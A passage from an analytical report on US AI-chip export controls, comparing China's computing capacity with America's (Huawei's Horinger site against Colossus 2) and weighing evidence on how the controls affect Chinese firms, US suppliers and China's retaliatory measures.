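At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share rises to at most 6 per cent. Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI computing power, so China's total would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But adding the chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD to the American total, alongside Nvidia's, would widen the gap again.

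Imports look very large compared with these figures. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the arithmetic capacity of all the chips Huawei will make this year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce until 2028 or 2029, which fits Epoch AI's estimates. The paper also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That fits Epoch AI's estimates only if every Huawei chip without Chinese HBM is excluded.

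Huawei has put off selling its AI chips around the world because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). It is still courting foreign customers with computing based in China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster of Ascend 950DTs for customers abroad began operating in November 2026 and cost about $150 million to build. If each chip cost $20,000, that budget would buy at most 7,500.

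### The Horinger data centre

Epoch AI has also tried to measure what Huawei has installed. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest by that measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain the method:

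1. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building. They left out one zone with too few units for AI servers.
2. From the type, size and number of units, they estimated how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" that spinning fans leave in an image. Three of the four buildings were running.
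4. They matched each building's opening date to the chips that Huawei had sold about four months earlier.

This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together worth 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the American site at 1,112,000, so the share is

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7.3 per cent.

The estimate for Horinger isn't based on direct observation of the chips, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 is fixed, Horinger could have from 3 to 13 per cent of its computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger was 89,000 until 6 November, according to its changelog, *AI data centers updates* (2026). Horinger may not be China's largest AI site, since Cottier and Bye think two others could match or slightly exceed it.

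The uncertainty doesn't change the general picture. A Google site in Nebraska already had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth building will raise Horinger's total to 104,000 by the end of December. Colossus 2 should reach 1,824,000 by the end of February, which would leave Horinger with less than 6 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

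### Serving models and training them

Chinese chips are already good enough to run strong models for large numbers of users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950s, and said the system was handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token (a word or part of one). Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

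The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed most of that text and kept the results. It found 97.2 per cent of the input in this cache, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports, so the chips had to process only

98,440 × 0.028 ≈ 2,800 tokens

of new text per request. Counting cached text, each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second, and without it 26,000. A service whose users send fresh text each time would need many more chips. These are DeepSeek's own figures for its own service, and they don't include a comparison with Nvidia chips doing the same work.

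Serving AI models suits Huawei's hardware for two reasons. First, the work divides into reading the prompt, which mainly needs arithmetic, and writing the answer, which mainly needs memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading and the 950DT for writing, so it can save its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for writing, which needs it most. Second, the work is easy to spread over many weaker chips.

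Training a large model is more easily disrupted, because a slow link or a software fault can delay thousands of chips at once. Huawei is responding by connecting more chips in each system, up to 8,192 in one due this quarter, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. But Nvidia's 72 chips can all communicate at full speed at once, while distant chips in Huawei's system share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how much this affects training.

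Software has been another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but never completed a run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Those who can't get Western chips can still train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

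The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If each chip had half the arithmetic capacity of an H100, the cluster had the capacity of 25,000 H100s, more than ten times the number of chips that DeepSeek used for V3. In theory, that would have been enough to train the model, and keeping 50,000 chips working together would have been the harder part.

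### What cheap electricity can make up for

Huawei makes up for weak chips by using more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports that its CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, outperforms an Nvidia rack of 72 chips but draws 559 kilowatts to the rack's 145, and uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same work. China's growing power supply makes this possible. Since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

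Epoch AI's figures for the two data centres show a similar difference:

- Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 megawatts ≈ 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt;
- Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 megawatts ≈ 1,180 per megawatt.

Huawei can afford the extra power. Electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. At that price, powering Horinger's computers at full load for a year would cost about $83 million, just over 1 per cent of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost to build. The chips and buildings are a bigger expense, at about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2.

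But more power can't make up for a shortage of chips. To match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 2,300 megawatts, which China could probably supply. It would also need almost 1.5 million chips, and it had sold only 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026.

DeepSeek's plan for a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DTs, described in Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, faces the same problem. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each 950DT needs about 1.8 kilowatts of electricity for computing, so a gigawatt would run around 560,000 chips. Huawei will make about 320,000 this year for all its customers.

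## Have the controls slowed China's AI, and at what cost?

The controls have made AI chips scarce in China, which has probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. Their effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge. Studies find that US restrictions shrink the Chinese companies they name but can also push Chinese firms to develop substitutes. American suppliers have lost sales in China, but there is little sign so far that this has hurt their research.

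### Lost machines and new customers

Some argue that the controls hold back Chinese chipmaking because of what China cannot buy, above all EUV scanners and foreign HBM. Others argue that the controls backfire because Chinese suppliers gained orders and experience when Washington kept better products out of China. The president of ITIF, a Washington think tank with corporate funders, argues in Tech Policy Press that Huawei has gained most.

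Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about making advanced chips in China. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. An analyst named Rasser told The Cipher Brief that this date was "not credible" for the most advanced chips.

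China's drive for self-reliance began long before the controls. Dohmen (2025) told a US congressional commission that President Hu Jintao launched a national campaign in 2006 to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and that Xi's government later reinforced it. Chinese companies have also become very strong in solar panels and electric cars without comparable controls forcing them to. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the Chinese supply chain Tesla helped to build now also serves Tesla's competitors.

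Beijing would have backed its chipmakers anyway, but the controls changed what private buyers wanted. Chinese companies that use older chips are switching to domestic suppliers partly as a hedge against future restrictions, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Government pressure and better Chinese products also play a part.

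The same paper cites a forecast by TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. A domestic share can rise without any increase in domestic output if imports fall. For example, if a country's buyers get 20 chips from local companies and 80 from abroad, a fall in imports to 20 raises the local share from 20 to 50 per cent but cuts the total from 100 chips to 40.

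SMIC was already making 7 nm chips by July 2022, three months before the October 2022 rules, with tools designed for 14 nm and above. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) reported this at the time. Huawei's 2023 phone, whose advanced processor appeared less than a year after the rules, is still commonly cited against the controls, and Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, treats it as proof that they failed. The phone showed that SMIC could use its 7 nm process for a major product, but not that SMIC had invented a way around the rules.

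### What happened to restricted Chinese companies

The best evidence that export controls encourage substitution comes from a study of a 2007 US rule on goods for military use in China, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). BIS drafted the rule to cover 77 customs categories but dropped 18 of them after a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods BIS dropped, before and after 2007. For example, if research spending had grown by 70 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, they would attribute the 50-point difference to the rule.

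The rule cut imports of the restricted goods from the United States by almost 90 per cent from their earlier average. Total imports of these goods fell by 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. The affected firms then increased research spending by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies. The response came mainly from firms not owned by the state, which suggests that they were replacing lost supplies and not just following government orders.

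This is good evidence that companies try harder to innovate when they lose an import, but a patent application doesn't show that they succeeded. The 2007 rule also covered a mix of electronics and machinery, much of it presumably easier to copy than an EUV scanner. BIS had dropped some goods partly because buyers could get them elsewhere, so the two groups of importers may have differed in how much they needed to innovate.

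*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being named on the Entity List reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. The study used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms on the list with firms not on it, before and after each listing. It found no significant change in solvency, so the average listed firm became much smaller but stayed in business.

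The three economists work for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They acknowledge that they could not systematically observe whether listed companies set up new affiliates, so some of the missing revenue may have moved to any new affiliates. The study also covers listed companies of every kind, not just chipmakers.

Evidence on how US sanctions affect Chinese firms' innovation is mixed. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) found that sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents produced by the firms they targeted, mainly because those firms worked less with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents lost less. But Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers in which listings led to more patents, better innovation performance or higher research spending as a share of revenue.

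Part of the disagreement may come from the last measure, research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue. Suppose a company with revenue of $100 million spends $10 million on research. After a listing, its revenue falls to $42 million and its research spending to $9 million. Its research intensity has risen from 10 to 21 per cent, although it is spending less on research.

The effects may also differ between a listed company and its suppliers. A listed company loses American parts, partners and some customers at once, while an unlisted Chinese toolmaker gains a customer that can no longer buy abroad. That would fit the progress of Chinese etching and deposition machines, but not lithography, where Chinese fabs have badly needed a domestic scanner for years and still don't have a competitive one. Demand helps most when engineers are capable of developing the missing product.

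### The share-listing study of September 2026

In September 2026 several outlets reported that US controls had helped China remove bottlenecks in its technology supply chain. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) attributes the finding to Morgan Stanley data, reported by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that listed between 2022 and 2026 on the Star Market, Shanghai's stock exchange board for technology companies.

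The data appear to be counts of listings, so they are weak evidence of what the controls caused. Companies usually take years to list, so many of the 229 were probably in business before October 2022. Beijing also opened the Star Market in 2019 to steer money towards technologies it considers strategic. The figures suggest that Chinese investors are funding a broad domestic supply chain. To show that the controls caused this, an analyst would have to compare suppliers of restricted products with suppliers of similar unrestricted ones, as Liu and colleagues did for 2007.

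### Where the orders went

European Commission researchers Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) analysed monthly export data in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*. They found that US chip exports fell significantly after Washington imposed controls alone, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported significantly more chip-making equipment. Klement puts the fall in US chip exports to China at 22 to 36 per cent.

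The study shows that other countries took some of the business, at least in the short term. It is less informative about whether China got what it needed, because trade totals don't distinguish machines for making car chips from those for making AI chips. Klement adds that China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. Most of that period was before the October 2022 rules, and much of China's growth was in older chips that BIS had chosen not to restrict.

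A better test would compare types of equipment. If controls speed up substitution, Chinese toolmakers should gain ground faster in the products BIS restricts than in unrestricted products that are equally difficult to make. Such products are hard to find because BIS deliberately restricts the most difficult ones.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese AI companies have been fairly open about being short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly called limited access to chips a major constraint, according to Feith, who argues for stricter controls in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

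These statements are somewhat credible because a company gains little from telling customers and investors that it is short of computing power. An executive might exaggerate to win subsidies or persuade Washington to relax the rules, but the rush for workstation cards and the high price of H200 servers also point to a shortage.

Some argue that the controls backfired because scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 rules, and compensated for the chips' limits with efficient designs and software. A Brookings article quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further, suggesting that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers have to learn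 to do more with less.

DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but its use of the H800 is a poor example of working under hardship, since the chip matched the H100's arithmetic speed. DeepSeek also published much of its work, so an American developer could use the same efficient methods on many more chips.

### Why the gap between models says little about chips

The best Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best American models by months. People cite this gap both as evidence that the controls have failed, because it is small, and as evidence that they work, because it hasn't closed.

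A rough calculation shows why the gap is hard to interpret. Assume that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, or about one twenty-fifth. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and used them in the same way as their American competitors, they would reach each result later by about

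log 25 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.9 years.

The yearly rate of improvement is an assumption, but any plausible rate gives a delay much longer than the gap between actual models. Chinese developers must therefore be making up most of the difference in other ways.

Chinese developers use many American chips, including rented and smuggled ones. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, say that these chips have helped Chinese developers catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. They can also read published research and train their models on the answers of American models. A developer that follows a proven approach spends less on failed experiments than the one that found it.

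American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between public models probably understates their lead. Test scores can also make models look closer in ability than they are in everyday use, because developers can prepare for well-known tests.

A model reflects the chips its developer had months earlier. A company that loses its rented chips in February may still publish a strong model in the spring, so a model released this month can't be used to judge the remote-access rule. The quality of a single model also reveals little about how many people its developer can serve or how many experiments it can run, which a chip shortage would probably affect first.

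The licensing deadline of 17 February 2027 for data centres with large Chinese customers could provide better evidence. If chips are the main constraint, developers that depended on those data centres should fall behind, with fewer large training runs and stricter limits on users than similar companies that own more of their hardware. If the two groups keep pace, that would weaken the case for the controls.

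*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. It projected that Chinese memory makers would be shipping HBM3 by 2026. But a delay of a few years could still matter a great deal in a field that changes this fast.

### Lost sales and research spending

Nvidia has the clearest losses. When BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Its other lost sales in China are partly due to Beijing's import limits.

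The wider figures are less direct:

- The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the loss in market value among affected American suppliers at $130 billion, according to CEPA, a think tank. This measures how investors marked down the companies, so it is neither an annual cost nor a total of lost sales.
- A US-China Business Council survey of 175 companies also found lost sales, as Seth (2026), in *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls*, reports. It covers tariffs as well as export controls.
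- In a later survey by the council, 82 per cent of companies with delayed export licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, uses this to argue that the delays mainly hurt American business.

The council represents companies that want to trade with China, and its members sell many things besides chips. If buyers can easily find a substitute for a product, such as an ordinary valve or sensor, that is a good argument against controlling it. The argument is weaker for Nvidia's best chips, which no Chinese company can match.

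Controls can also reduce business that the rules don't restrict. A US Census Bureau paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, studied the 2014 US limits on exports to Russia. Affected American firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia. They also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Russia was a much smaller market than China, so the effects of the China controls may differ in size. The paper also finds that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

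The main long-term worry is that the controls will hurt American chip research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that American chip companies fund their next generation of products from current sales, so they could eventually lose their technical lead if they lose the Chinese market. Bloomfield and Gordon think controls also weaken the incentive to invest, and call the present system the worst of both worlds because key technology still leaks to China.

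So far the evidence doesn't support the worry about research. A 2024 CSIS study of thirty companies found no negative effect on innovation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The study was early, though, and the big toolmakers were selling more to China than before the controls, so they had little lost revenue to make up. Nvidia did lose its Chinese customers, but buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. The argument that lost sales hurt research would be much stronger if demand for AI chips fell, or if the MATCH Act took away a large part of the toolmakers' Chinese sales.

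Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and wants Washington to combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in domestic research. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many lost sales a given delay is worth. The answer depends on what people expect AI to be able to do in the years gained.

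### China's official objections

Beijing rejects the security argument for the controls. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua reported in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). He said Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far, held back China's high-tech industries without justification and interfered with normal trade and scientific cooperation between China and other countries. He also said the rule went against understandings the two governments had reached.

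China's commerce ministry made a similar complaint in June, after BIS confirmed that its chip controls covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The ministry accused the United States of seriously harming Chinese companies and the stability of global chip supply, and called for an end to "discriminatory measures", according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

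The Dutch government similarly objects to Washington deciding what foreign companies may sell, but Beijing has begun to claim the same kind of authority.

### Minerals, blacklists and penalties for compliance

China has responded most effectively by restricting minerals. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, the country has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Beijing can restrict rare earths with unusually little harm to itself. Restricting batteries would be far riskier for China. Licensing also lets Chinese officials see into foreign supply chains, since applicants have to explain who needs the material.

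Beijing has extended its restrictions in several steps:

- In October 2025 it announced export controls that also applied outside China and threatened the supply of rare earths to foreign magnet and chip manufacturers. It later suspended them.
- On 24 February 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese firms and limited what foreign companies could sell them, as Rhodium Group reports.
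- On 22 June 2026 it barred 46 American companies from certain government purchases and cut off 10 from some dual-use goods. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected little immediate commercial effect.

China's export-control and watch lists grew from 39 entries in January 2026 to 136 in June, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. Japanese companies and organisations accounted for 80 of them.

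In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that China's rare-earth controls frightened the US government into a technology truce that may sacrifice a long-term advantage. Bresnick also co-wrote the 2022 ChinaFile article, which warned that overly broad limits on older equipment would be self-defeating. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want strict limits on AI chips and loose ones on ordinary tools.

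China's controls could backfire in the same way as America's. When Beijing cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, companies elsewhere found other supplies and innovated more, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite. But new mines and processing plants take years to build, so the threat of restrictions will probably remain useful for some time.

Beijing also pressures companies that obey American rules. Besides this year's decrees on breaking contracts, its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A European toolmaker could therefore face a penalty in China if it stopped servicing a Chinese fab because of American law, and could lose its American parts if it continued. Companies with staff, factories or unpaid invoices in China are more exposed to Chinese penalties than those that only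 ship goods there.

### China's own controls on AI

China also restricts exports of its own technology. Trivium China distinguishes between the country's controls on dual-use goods, which Beijing has used to retaliate against Washington, and a lesser-known catalogue, dating from 2001, of industrial technologies that companies may not freely send abroad. In June 2026 a team of Chinese scientists proposed limits in 63 technology sectors, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026).

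On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that technology already public through research papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and that the ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable. One stated aim is to prevent misuse. Until the ministry publishes a final list, companies must register exports of these 23 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

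The draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website or API. A Chinese developer running an unpublished model on 2,000 rented H100s in Malaysia might therefore need Beijing's permission to send the model there, and the data centre might need a licence from Washington to supply the computing power. If the developer had already published the model for download, a Malaysian company could run it for its own customers without either government's permission, provided it already had the chips.
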